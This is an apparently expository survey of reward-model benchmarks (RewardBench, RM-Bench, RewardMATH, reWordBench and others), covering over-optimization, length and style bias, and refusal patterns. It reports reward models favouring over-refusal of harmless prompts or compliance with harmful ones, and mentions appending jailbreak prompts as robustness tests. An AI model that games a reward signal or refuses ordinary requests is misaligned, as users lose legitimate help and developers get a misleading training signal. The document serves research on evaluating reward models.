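The Chat items come from AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, two existing tests of chat models. Most items pair an answer from a strong model with one from a weak model. In the easiest subset, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen answers and Alpaca 7B, a small early chat model, wrote the rejected ones. Another subset uses a strong and a weak model whose answers have the same average length, so a reward model can't do well there just by favouring longer answers.

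Chat Hard has 37 pairs of MT-Bench answers with similar ratings. The other 419 pairs come from LLMBar, a set of comparisons for testing language models that act as judges. Of these, 319 are designed to make the wrong answer attractive. That answer is often well written but responds to a slightly different instruction, as in the example about rivers.

The Safety section has 490 harmful prompts, for which the chosen answer is a refusal. The other 250 prompts are harmless but contain words that might trigger a refusal, such as "kill", and for these the chosen answer is a helpful reply.

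The Reasoning section contains 164 programming problems in each of six languages. Each problem has a correct program and a faulty one, which often differ by only one or two tokens. The section also has 447 mathematics problems, each with a correct solution written by a person and an incorrect one written by a model.

Lambert and colleagues built most of the pairs semi-automatically and then checked them by hand. They acknowledge that only certain subsets of the benchmark contain human preference data. A high score therefore means that a reward model can detect errors and unsuitable answers, but people choosing between two good answers also care about other things.

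The researchers added a fifth section, Prior Sets, for consistency with earlier work. It has about 17,200 comparisons from the test sets of Anthropic, OpenAI's summarization project and Stanford Human Preferences.

### How the overall score works

Each section's score is an accuracy between 0 and 100. Prior Sets counts half as much as the others because its labels are noisy and its tasks poorly defined:

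score = (Chat + Chat Hard + Safety + Reasoning + 0.5 × Prior Sets) / 4.5

ArmoRM scored 96.9, 76.8, 92.2 and 97.3 on the four main sections and 74.3 on Prior Sets. With Prior Sets given half weight, the scores sum to 400.35, and dividing by 4.5 gives a weighted average of 89.0.

RewardBench's sections have equal weight despite their very different sizes. Lambert and colleagues also gave mathematics and programming equal weight within Reasoning, although there are more than twice as many programming items. One Chat item therefore affects the overall score about 5.5 times as much as one programming item.

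For models with no Prior Sets score, the paper averages only the four main sections. This usually raises their overall scores, since Prior Sets scores tend to be low. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted to act as a judge, scores 88.1 on this basis, just behind ArmoRM's 89.0 including Prior Sets. On the four main sections alone, ArmoRM averages 90.8.

### The 2024 results

| Model | Type | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Prior Sets |
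|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | Separate ratings, combined | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | Single score | 81.6 | 98.0 | 65.6 | 81.2 | 86.3 | 71.7 |
| Starling-RM-34B | Single score | 81.4 | 96.9 | 57.2 | 88.2 | 88.5 | 71.4 |
| Tülu 2 DPO 70B | DPO | 76.1 | 97.5 | 60.5 | 83.9 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | Prompted judge | 75.4 | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 | 70.4 |
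| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | DPO | 69.8 | 57.3 | 70.2 | 76.3 | 89.6 | 41.2 |
| PairRM | Compares two answers | 59.2 | 90.2 | 52.2 | 40.1 | 49.0 | 69.6 |

The Chat section was too easy from the start. Of the 20 highest-ranked open models, 18 scored above 90. Even the larger SteamSHP model, whose overall score of 49.4 was slightly below chance, got 85.5 percent of the Chat items right.

Chat Hard separated the models much better. Starling-RM-7B scored 98.0 on Chat but 45.8 on Chat Hard. It got 80.0 percent of the ordinary LLMBar pairs right but did badly on most of the adversarial ones. On 92 items where the rejected answer responds to a similar instruction written by GPT-4, it was right only 23.9 percent of the time, far below chance, so something in the wrong answers must have raised their scores. Lambert and colleagues explain that both answers are often written in a similar style and most reward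 models struggle to detect a small change of subject.

Starling-RM-34B did no better than the 7B model on the 134 adversarial items with neighbouring instructions. Both got 31.3 percent right, though the 34B model got 91.0 percent of the ordinary LLMBar pairs right. ArmoRM got 67.9 percent on the same adversarial items, and GPT-4 Turbo, acting as a judge, got 53.0 percent.

Some of the adversarial subsets are small, and the paper doesn't report error bars. On a subset of 47 items, an accuracy near 50 percent has a standard error of about 7 points, so a difference of a few points between two models could easily be due to chance. Starling-RM-7B's failures, however, are much too large to be explained that way.

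The larger Tülu 2 DPO models scored higher, with 71.7 at 7 billion parameters, 73.4 at 13 billion and 76.1 at 70 billion. Qwen's chat models did not improve consistently with size, scoring 68.7, 69.8 and 68.2 at 7, 14 and 72 billion. ArmoRM, with 8 billion parameters, beat all of them. Lambert and colleagues attribute much of the recent progress to newer base models and preference datasets.

### Three patterns of refusal

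On the Safety section, some models distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, some preferred refusals almost everywhere, and some preferred compliance almost everywhere.

| Model | Prefers refusal, dangerous prompts | Prefers refusal, offensive prompts | Prefers answer, harmless prompts with trigger words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 93.0% | 97.0% | 87.2% |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 93.0% | 83.0% | 41.6% |
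| UltraRM-13B | 18.0% | 21.0% | 94.8% |

UltraRM-13B preferred the refusal on only 18 percent of the dangerous prompts. In training, it would usually reward a policy more for complying with such prompts than for refusing them. Lambert and colleagues describe models like this as focused on helpfulness without a strong notion of safety. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat had the opposite fault, preferring a helpful reply on only 41.6 percent of the harmless prompts with trigger words, so its scores would push a policy towards refusing ordinary questions.

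How developers filter the preference data can make a large difference to RewardBench scores. Zephyr-7B-alpha and Zephyr-7B-beta are chat models trained with DPO on differently filtered versions of UltraFeedback. The alpha model scored higher on Safety (74.3 to 61.0), but the beta model scored higher on Chat (95.3 to 91.6). Lambert and colleagues attribute the Safety gap to the removal of refusals from the data.

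The paper's Safety scores appear to contain a mistake. XSTest, one of the sources, supplied 154 prompts that a model should refuse and 250 that it should answer, but the Safety scores match the scores on the individual subsets only if these two numbers are swapped. With the correct sizes, ArmoRM's Safety score would be 90.5 instead of 92.2, and its overall score would be 88.6. The swap favours models that refuse too often. Correcting it would lower Qwen1.5-14B-Chat's Safety score from 76.3 to 71.2 and raise UltraRM-13B's from 54.3 to 58.0. The swap doesn't affect the individual percentages in the table above.

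### DPO models on older data

DPO models did fairly well on the four main sections but were close to chance on Prior Sets. Tülu 2 DPO 70B scored 52.8 there and the 13B version scored 49.5, while most of the leading reward models that output a single score got between 71 and 75.

Training data may explain part of the gap, since UltraRM and PairRM trained on other portions of the same human comparisons. But the Starling models didn't, and the 34B version still scored 71.4. GPT-4's labels don't fully explain the gap either, since Starling also learned from them. Eurus-RM-7B and Zephyr-7B-beta both started from Mistral 7B and trained on UltraFeedback, yet Eurus scored 71.7 on Prior Sets and Zephyr 52.2. This suggests that the training method contributes to the gap, although Eurus also trained on other data. Lambert and colleagues leave the question open.

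Testing a DPO model also depends on having the right starting model. When the researchers left it out and compared only the trained model's probabilities, Tülu 2 DPO 13B's average on the four main sections fell from 78.8 to 62.9. Using a similar but wrong starting model reduced other models to roughly chance accuracy. Qwen's documentation doesn't identify the starting model, so the results for its chat models are less certain than the rest. Without any starting model, Qwen1.5-14B-Chat gained 30.7 points on Chat and lost 29.1 on Chat Hard.

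### The same items in 23 languages

RewardBench is in English, but companies use reward models to train chatbots for speakers of many languages. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) translated the four main sections into 23 languages with Google Translate. People then checked the translations, and the researchers removed items with serious errors or with ideas that only make sense in English, leaving 2,869 items per language. They also added 800 comparisons of translations between English and either German or Chinese, using ratings from human translators.

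All of the roughly 25 models tested did worse on average in the other languages than in English. The average drop was 3 percent for language models acting as judges and more than 8 percent for DPO models and reward models that output a score. The largest drop was over 13 percent. Models that did well in English tended to do well in the other languages, with a correlation of 0.92 between the two sets of scores.

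The average does not show the large differences between languages. URM, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 79.8 in Spanish and 64.0 in Hebrew, while GPT-4 Turbo scored between 81.9 and 85.2 in all 23 languages. Scores fell most on ordinary chat, by 20.8 points for URM and 20.4 for Tülu 2 DPO 13B. Among the ten best models, Reasoning scores fell by only 2.3 points on average, perhaps because code and formulas barely change in translation.

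Gureja and colleagues found that reward models did better when the translation was better, so some of the gap comes from the quality of Google Translate's output. They also found that models often changed their choice on the same item from one language to another. Gemma 2 9B was more accurate than Llama 3 70B across the 23 languages, but Llama's choices agreed more often with the ones it made in English.

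### Reused prompts and crowded scores

Lambert and colleagues took most of their prompts from existing tests of chat models, which made the benchmark quick to build. But developers also use AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and the programming problems to test finished policies. If they choose a reward model for its scores on these prompts and then test the policy on the same ones, the result may be a poor measure of how the policy handles new requests. Reuse also makes contamination more likely, as the matches in Skywork's training data later showed. For the successor benchmark, Malik and colleagues collected new prompts from people, and models score about 20 points lower on average than on RewardBench.

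Comparing only two answers also makes high scores easier to reach. Suppose a reward model reliably picks the correct answer on 80 percent of items and picks at random on the rest. With two answers per item, half of its random picks would be right, and it would score 90 percent. With ten answers, the same model would score 82 percent.

By the time Lambert and colleagues published the paper in a conference volume in April 2025, the best scores were already close to the maximum. Skywork's 27B model had scored 94.3. AIMS's *RewardBench* entry, in a Stanford database that records results for 118 models, now lists the benchmark as saturated. When most models are right on nearly every item, the differences between their scores depend on a few difficult or badly labelled pairs.

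### RewardMATH and the mathematics items

The most detailed criticism concerns the 447 mathematics items. Kim, Kang and colleagues at Yonsei University pointed out in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) that people wrote all the correct solutions, while a version of GPT-4 that had not gone through RLHF wrote all the incorrect ones.

Human-written solutions often skip steps that language models tend to spell out. In their later work, the researchers found that the human solutions averaged 218.9 tokens and model-written versions averaged 407.1. A reward model could therefore score well by preferring short solutions, or by recognizing human writing, without checking the mathematics. That preference would be useless in training, where a language model writes every answer.

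The researchers built a benchmark, RewardMATH, from problems in MATH500, a standard set of 500 competition problems that RewardBench also draws on. They had GPT-4 rewrite the human solutions step by step so that they would look model-written, and paired each one with nine incorrect solutions from various models. A reward model gets credit only if it scores the correct solution above all nine, so random guessing would score 10 percent.

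*AceMath* (2024), which describes a family of mathematics models and reward models, contrasts accuracies above 95 percent on RewardBench's mathematics items with about 30 percent or lower for most reward models on RewardMATH. Part of the drop comes from RewardMATH's stricter rule, which requires a reward model to beat all nine wrong solutions. If a model beats each one 95 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will beat all nine 63 percent of the time (0.95⁹ ≈ 0.63). Errors probably cluster on the harder problems, which would raise this figure. The rest of the drop, from at least 63 percent to about 30, must come from the solutions themselves. A score of 30 percent is still well above chance, and if errors are independent, it corresponds to beating each wrong solution about 87 percent of the time.

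The models' ranking changed too. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* reports that a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model from the OpenAssistant project was near the top on RewardBench's mathematics items. On RewardMATH it scored below Beaver-7B-v2.0, which had come last on RewardBench. InternLM2-7B-Reward came first on RewardMATH. Apart from the GPT-4 family, most language models acting as judges scored close to zero because they gave correct and incorrect solutions the same rating, and a tie doesn't count as a win.

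The researchers also mention findings that about 20 percent of the annotations in PRM800K, the OpenAI dataset behind these items, are wrong. These annotations concern individual steps, and a solution with one mislabelled step can still be incorrect, so the share of RewardBench's pairs with the wrong label is not necessarily 20 percent.

### Does a high score predict a good policy?

Lambert and colleagues wrote that "a crucial next step is needed" to connect RewardBench scores with usefulness in RLHF, and that experiments with best-of-N sampling and PPO were under way. They also noted that the distribution of scores differed greatly between reward models, and that nobody knew which distribution would work best in training.

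The Yonsei researchers found almost no correlation between reward models' scores on RewardBench's mathematics items and the results of policies optimized with those models. Scores on RewardMATH correlated strongly with the policies' results.

In a follow-up, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tried to find out which features of RewardMATH were responsible. They took 14 open reward models and measured how badly each one suffered from over-optimization. They had a policy write 1,024 solutions to each of the 500 problems and used best-of-N sampling with larger and larger N. As N grew, they tracked the score from the reward model and the share of picked solutions that were actually correct. They fitted a smooth curve to each and measured the gap between them:

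γ = (area between the two curves) / (area under the true-quality curve)

A γ of zero means the reward model's score rises and falls exactly with true quality. Measuring γ takes more than 500,000 generated solutions per reward model, so a benchmark that predicts it with less computation would be valuable.

The researchers then built 16 versions of a mathematics benchmark and checked how well the 14 reward models' scores on each version predicted their γ. The table gives r², the share of the variation in γ that a straight-line fit explains, for two different policies:

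| Correct solution | Incorrect solutions | r², MetaMath-Mistral 7B | r², Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | One, from GPT-4 without RLHF (as in RewardBench) | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Written by a person | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
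| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, from randomly chosen models | 0.94 | 0.80 |

Scores under RewardBench's design predict almost nothing. Changing only the correct solutions or only the incorrect ones improves prediction a little, and changing both improves it a great deal. Increasing the number of incorrect solutions from one to nine adds less. The main fault in RewardBench's mathematics items was therefore the mismatch between the correct and incorrect solutions. A benchmark with only two answers per item can still be informative if the answers look alike.

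A design that predicts γ well may not predict PPO results well. One of the designs most closely related to γ, with an r² of about 0.9, had an r² of only 0.74 with the performance of PPO-trained policies, while another design exceeded 0.83. Kim and colleagues suggest that counting an item as right only when every correct solution outscores every incorrect one suits best-of-N sampling, which uses only the top answer. PPO learns from the scores of all the answers, so it depends more on a stable signal than on a perfect ranking.

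These results are strongest for mathematics, where anyone can check whether an answer is correct. The researchers also tested their design on programming and safety, using nine reward models and best-of-16 sampling. On programming, it predicted results better than RewardBench did. On safety, the linear relationship was not statistically significant, although the rank correlation was above 0.6. For open-ended chat, a later study compared nine reward models using human votes and found that RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results.

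## RM-Bench and reWordBench: tests of style bias and rewording

The RewardMATH results suggest that a reward model can score well on a benchmark by recognizing how the correct answers are written. Length is the best documented shortcut of this kind. Researchers had noticed for years that RLHF made answers longer, but most dismissed this as a side effect of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of RLHF's apparent improvement came from length.

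Researchers trained reward models and policies from Llama 7B on three datasets: OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, a Stack Exchange set that ranks technical answers by upvotes, and RLCD, a set of synthetic conversations in which a model wrote both the better and the worse replies. PPO increased the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack Exchange, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

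To separate the effect of length from other causes of higher reward, the researchers sorted the answers into groups 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after PPO within each group. Gains within a group can't come from a shift to longer answers. These gains made up 2 percent of the total on WebGPT, 27 percent on RLCD and 53 percent on Stack Exchange. The WebGPT figure is unreliable because PPO lengthened the answers so much that few groups contained answers from both before and after. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the answers shorter, the share was 15 percent.

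Singhal and colleagues then removed the reward model and ran PPO with a reward based only on length:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

L is a target length, set at 156 tokens for WebGPT. An answer of 156 tokens earns 1, and an answer of 78 tokens earns 0.5. The table shows how often each method's answers beat those of the starting model:

| Method | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
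| PPO with a trained reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight answers, no training | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The judges were language models imitating human annotators, and they may favour longer answers. That bias can't fully explain length-only PPO's wins, because on WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers gave longer answers than length-only PPO but won less often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty stops the policy from padding its answers with repetition, so the answers have to become more descriptive to reach the target length.

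### Why reward models favour length

The preference data favours longer answers only slightly. The longer answer was preferred in 55.7 percent of WebGPT pairs, 59.6 percent of Stack Exchange pairs and 63.1 percent of RLCD pairs. But when the reward models scored eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively.

To explain the difference, the researchers tracked the gap between the two scores for each training pair. For most pairs it stayed near zero, so the reward models learned little from them. Where the gap was large, the models had mostly scored the longer answer higher, both when they ranked the pair correctly and when they ranked it incorrectly. The reward models seem to have relied heavily on a small number of easy pairs in which length was enough to identify the better answer.

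The obvious remedy is to remove pairs until the longer answer is preferred as often as the shorter one. On Stack Exchange, this eliminated the correlation with length but reduced accuracy from 70 to 61.9 percent. The resulting policy still wrote shorter answers than the starting model and beat the ordinary PPO policy 57 percent of the time. On WebGPT, accuracy fell to 52.6 percent, barely above chance. On RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62 even after balancing.

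Another remedy added pairs in which the rejected answer was a good answer to a different prompt. This roughly halved the correlation on WebGPT and reduced it by about a third on the other two datasets, with no loss of accuracy. But the resulting policy did better than the ordinary one only on Stack Exchange. None of the remedies, including several changes to PPO, worked on all three datasets.

### How RM-Bench separates style from correctness

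RewardBench often pairs a strong model's answer with a weak model's, so a reward model can choose correctly by recognizing the strong model's style. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write both answers in *RM-Bench* wherever they could. The benchmark, built by researchers at Fudan University, Tsinghua University and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, covers chat, mathematics, programming and safety.

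For chat, the researchers showed GPT-4o 23 examples of sentences corrupted by a single mistake and asked it to corrupt a correct answer in the same way. In one item, the correct answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong answer says quantum entanglement. Human annotators checked every pair. For mathematics and programming, they sampled several answers from GPT-4o and used known solutions and automatic tests to pick one correct and one incorrect answer. The safety items pair a refusal with a compliant answer, as RewardBench's do, so the two answers differ far more. An uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful answers.

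GPT-4o then produced three versions of every answer. The original was long and formatted in Markdown, with headings, lists and bold text. GPT-4o removed the formatting to make a detailed plain version, then summarized that to make a concise one. Correct chat answers average 40 tokens in the concise version, 351 in the detailed plain version and 423 in the formatted original.

Three correct versions and three wrong versions give nine comparisons per prompt:

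| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct, concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct, detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct, formatted** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Normal accuracy is the average of the three cells on the diagonal, where both answers have the same style. Easy accuracy is the average of the three cells below it, where the correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted, so a preference for that style helps. Hard accuracy is the average of the three cells above it, where the wrong answer is the longer or more heavily formatted one.

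FsfairX, a Llama 3 8B reward model, scored 93.3 percent on the easy chat comparisons, 72.1 on the normal ones and 18.6 on the hard ones. The correct answers make the same claims at all three levels, and so do the wrong answers, so the drop must come from style. A reward model that always chose the longer, more formatted answer would score 100 on easy comparisons, about 50 on normal ones and 0 on hard ones. Its average would be about 50, the same as random guessing, so the overall average can't distinguish a strong style bias from an inability to recognize correct answers.

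### Hard accuracy in 2024

Liu, Yao and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. The first three columns in this table average the four subject areas equally, and the last two show hard accuracy in chat and mathematics:

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Hard, chat | Hard, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward 8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 33.9 | 28.4 |
| URM 8B | 84.0 | 73.2 | 53.0 | 43.9 | 42.0 |
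| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 52.1 | 43.0 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 82.6 | 71.6 | 50.7 | 23.7 | 67.4 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 87.2 | 70.2 | 40.2 | 16.8 | 38.5 |
| Tülu 2 DPO 13B | 86.9 | 66.7 | 37.7 | 31.9 | 24.7 |
| SOLAR 10.7B (DPO) | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 80.3 | 60.0 |

Skywork-Reward had the highest overall average, 70.1, but its hard accuracy was 46.6 percent, below the chance level of 50 percent. Safety comparisons raised that figure, because telling a refusal from a compliant answer is easy in any style. Skywork-Reward scored 33.9 on hard chat, 28.4 on hard mathematics and 30.7 on hard programming comparisons, so it must have scored about 93 on hard safety comparisons to reach that average. In the other three areas, it chose the wrong answer 66 to 72 percent of the time when that answer had the more attractive style.

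A reward model can score well on hard comparisons without reliably identifying the better answer. SOLAR did better on hard comparisons than on easy ones, which means it favoured shorter or plainer answers. In mathematics it scored 60.0 on hard comparisons, 52.3 on normal ones and 44.5 on easy ones. It could barely tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, but its unusual style preference raised its hard score. The easy and hard scores therefore need to be read together, and a small gap between them matters as much as a high hard score.

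The hard chat comparisons also rest on the assumption that correctness outweighs everything else. Wrong answers in the formatted style average 489 tokens, about 12 times the length of the concise correct ones, and may contain only one mistake each. Some readers might prefer them for the extra information. This objection is much weaker in mathematics and programming, where a wrong solution is of little use.

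Rating correctness and verbosity separately didn't solve the problem. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward gives each answer both ratings, which should in principle keep the two qualities apart. When the researchers plotted these ratings, correct and wrong answers formed separate groups only in safety. In mathematics and programming, the groups overlapped heavily.

*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent scores. Skywork's first 27B model, which scored 93.8 on RewardBench, averaged 67.3 on RM-Bench. ArmoRM averaged 67.7 despite its built-in correction for length. The researchers' own 8-billion-parameter model, which writes out a judgment before choosing, averaged 75.7, the highest score in their comparison. They didn't include Skywork-Reward-V2 or report hard accuracy, so these figures can't show how much style bias remains in the best current models.

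### Hard accuracy and the style of trained policies

A reward model with a strong style bias should produce a policy that relies on style. Liu, Yao and colleagues tested this with four reward models from AI2's Tülu 2.5 series, each trained on 60,000 pairs from a different dataset. AI2 had used each one to train a policy with PPO, with the same starting model and settings. The researchers compared each policy's score on Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark, with its score after an adjustment for length and Markdown. The adjustment lowers the score more for a policy that relies on style.

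Policies trained with reward models that had higher hard chat accuracy lost less. The four reward models' hard chat accuracies were 12.6, 15.9, 20.2 and 52.8 percent. But the first three are close together, so the trend depends mostly on the fourth, which was trained on Anthropic's data. That dataset could have reduced the policy's reliance on style for reasons other than the reward model's hard chat accuracy.

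The researchers also compared the four reward models' RM-Bench scores with their policies' results in mathematics, programming and safety. The correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07), against 0.21 (p = 0.51) for RewardBench scores. Neither is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The researchers used hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but normal accuracy for programming, reasoning that code is usually written in one style. Choosing the measure separately for each subject makes a high correlation easier to find. They warn that the relationship may not hold with other base models or training methods.

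### Changes that should not affect the ranking

A reward model can also fail when both answers change in the same way. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, took RewardBench's items and applied 28 changes that should leave the better answer better. The researchers, at Meta and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, grouped the changes into three kinds:

| Kind of change | Examples |
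|---|---|
| Controlled | Put ten quotation marks on each side of the text; add spaces around punctuation; append a meaningless phrase such as "and true is true" |
| Naturalistic | Paraphrase; translate into Spanish and back five times; convert to speech and back; add typing errors |
| Targeted at one subject | Shorten the variable names in a program; swap the way two mathematics solutions present their final answers; add a known jailbreak prompt to a harmful request |

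Some of these changes make an answer worse, such as putting odd-looking quotation marks around it, so a lower score would be reasonable. But both answers get the same change, so the order of their scores shouldn't change. The researchers measured how many percentage points of accuracy each reward model lost.

reWordBench tested seven of the leading reward models that output a score and three that generate a verdict, all chosen from the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024. Both types lost substantial accuracy, as did both small and large models. The more adversarial changes usually did the most damage, in many cases pushing accuracy below chance. One such change adds the comment "bad" to every line of a correct program and "good" to every line of the faulty one. Ordinary changes such as typing errors also caused large drops. The score-based model with the highest original accuracy lost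 first place after 18 of the 28 changes, so RewardBench's ranking depends partly on how its items are worded.

The mathematics items have another flaw besides those the Yonsei researchers found. Every correct solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, while every incorrect solution puts it under the heading "Answer", so a reward model could learn to rely on the box. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics, accuracy fell in one case from over 95 percent to 73 percent. Scores fell for correct solutions and rose for incorrect ones.

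Accuracy understates the problem for PPO because some changes moved both answers' scores a great deal without changing their order. PPO trains on the scores themselves, so Wu and colleagues expect such jumps to make training less stable.

### Training on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues tried to make a reward model more robust by training it to score a paraphrase the same as the original. They had Llama 3 70B paraphrase every answer in HelpSteer2. If s is the human rating of answer y, and y′ is the paraphrase, the loss is:

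loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + α (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

The first part penalizes scores that differ from the human rating. The second penalizes any difference between the scores of the two versions, and the researchers weight it by α, which they set to 10. Suppose people rated an answer 3.0, and the reward model gives the original 3.2 and the paraphrase 2.7. The first part is 0.2² = 0.04 and the second is 10 × 0.5² = 2.5, so the training mostly pulls the two scores together.

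For comparison, the researchers trained a standard model without paraphrases and another that treated each paraphrase as an extra answer with the same rating. The table shows accuracy on the original items, then on the changed ones:

| Section | Standard | Paraphrases as extra data | Paraphrase penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 93.0 → 80.8 | 90.5 → 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 54.1 | 67.5 → 54.6 | 66.4 → 57.7 |
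| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 79.8 → 72.6 | 78.9 → 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9 | 85.2 → 67.0 | 84.9 → 69.1 |

The paraphrase penalty roughly halved the loss of accuracy on Chat Hard, from 16.6 to 8.7 points. But more than half of that improvement came from a 4.2-point fall in accuracy on the original items, while accuracy on the changed items rose by 3.6 points. On Safety, the model became less accurate on both the original and the changed items. Wu and colleagues think this is because HelpSteer2 contains no items specifically about safety.

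The gains on Chat and Reasoning are more convincing. The model was trained only on paraphrases, but it also became more robust to other changes. On Reasoning, the average loss from changes other than paraphrasing fell from 21.9 to 16.6 points, although the training data wasn't designed to cover code or arithmetic. That loss is still large, however, and on Chat Hard the loss from paraphrasing fell only from 6.6 to 6.4 points.

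The researchers then used the standard and robust reward models to choose the best of 64 answers from the same policy. Llama 3 70B, acting as judge, preferred the robust model's choices more often, in up to 59 percent of cases. The robust model also did better when the researchers fine-tuned the policy on the winning answers.

To check whether the judge was just favoring longer responses, the researchers looked only at pairs whose lengths differed by at most three tokens. The robust model still won 58 and 57 percent of the time in the two best-of-64 tests, but only 52 percent after fine-tuning. Each check used between 100 and 250 pairs, so 52 percent can't be distinguished from a tie. The judge was also the model that wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers didn't run a human evaluation.

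Other researchers have since used reWordBench to test their own methods. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses it to compare a new training method, Crome, with standard training and an earlier method called RRM, on reward models built from Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5.

### Biases that people share and biases they do not

Neither benchmark measures how much people care about style. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) separately tested length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. They also asked people to judge the same pairs.

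For each feature, the researchers collected 100 prompts and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to exaggerate the feature. Rewriting also changes other things, such as word choice, so they had GPT-4o rewrite the exaggerated version to remove the feature, then compared the two rewrites. Since GPT-4o had written both, the main remaining difference should be the feature. Three people judged each pair and the majority decided, except for the vagueness pairs, which the researchers judged themselves because they required technical knowledge.

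The study tested four open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on Skywork's cleaned preference data. Averaged across the five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 percent of the pairs.

The reward models preferred the longer version 60.1 percent of the time, compared with 33.7 percent for people. They preferred the version with more jargon 47.5 percent of the time, compared with 20.9 percent for people. At these rates, reward models and people would disagree on about 49 percent of the jargon pairs if their choices were unrelated. They actually disagreed on more than 50 percent, so the reward models' choices gave no useful information about when people like technical language. Disagreement was also above 50 percent for vagueness.

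Reward models and people mostly agreed about structure, however. The models preferred the more structured version 89.5 percent of the time, people preferred it about as often, and the two disagreed on only about 13 percent of the pairs. A preference for lists is therefore acceptable in itself, but it becomes a fault when it outweighs a factual error, as in RM-Bench's hard comparisons.

Similar overall rates can also hide disagreement on individual pairs. People chose the more sycophantic answer about half the time and the reward models slightly less often, but the models disagreed with people on 40.6 percent of the pairs. Three commercial language models acting as judges chose the sycophantic answer about 75 to 85 percent of the time.

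Some of the disagreement comes from the human labels. Each label is based on only three votes, and after the researchers removed ties and split votes, average agreement ranged from 71.9 percent for length to 85.7 percent for vagueness. All four reward models were also trained on the same data, so the results may not apply to models trained on other datasets.

That data has some of the same biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined a sample of 2,500 pairs from it. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was chosen 65.5 percent of the time. When only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4 percent of the time. They describe these as human choices, but ArmoRM supplied most of the labels in Skywork's dataset. The imbalance may therefore come partly from ArmoRM's biases, which later reward models learned.

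### Adding pairs that penalize a bias

To correct the biases, the researchers took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. The chosen answer stayed the same. They fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these new pairs for each feature, with some ordinary pairs mixed in for structure and jargon. The table shows the changes in percentage points:

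| Feature | Preference for the exaggerated version | Disagreement with people | 95% interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, but only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance would explain. The intervals may be somewhat too wide, because the calculation treats the results before and after fine-tuning as separate samples even though they come from the same pairs. Still, the estimated improvement for length is small. The corrected models chose the longer version less often but were hardly better at choosing it when people did.

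Much of this happens because the feature appears only in rejected answers in the new training pairs, so the reward model learns to penalize it everywhere. This works well for vagueness, which people rarely want in an answer to a technical question. The reward models already matched people's overall preference on structure, so a general penalty moved them away from it. To correct length or sycophancy properly, the data would also need pairs in which people prefer the longer or more agreeable answer.

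When the researchers combined the pairs for length, jargon and vagueness in one training run, all three biases fell and the average RewardBench score dropped by about 0.9 points. They take this as evidence that the correction does little harm. It also means that a reward model can become much less biased towards jargon and vagueness with almost no effect on its RewardBench score, so developers can't rely on that score to detect these biases.

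Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't train a policy with the corrected reward models, so their results don't show whether the policy's answers would improve. With their method, developers also have to identify a bias before they can write pairs against it, and some biases are hard to anticipate. Liu, Yao and colleagues found that one Tülu 2.5 reward model strongly preferred programming answers that contained code with no explanation, the opposite of the usual preference for longer answers.

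## Audits of social bias and of prompts on which people disagree

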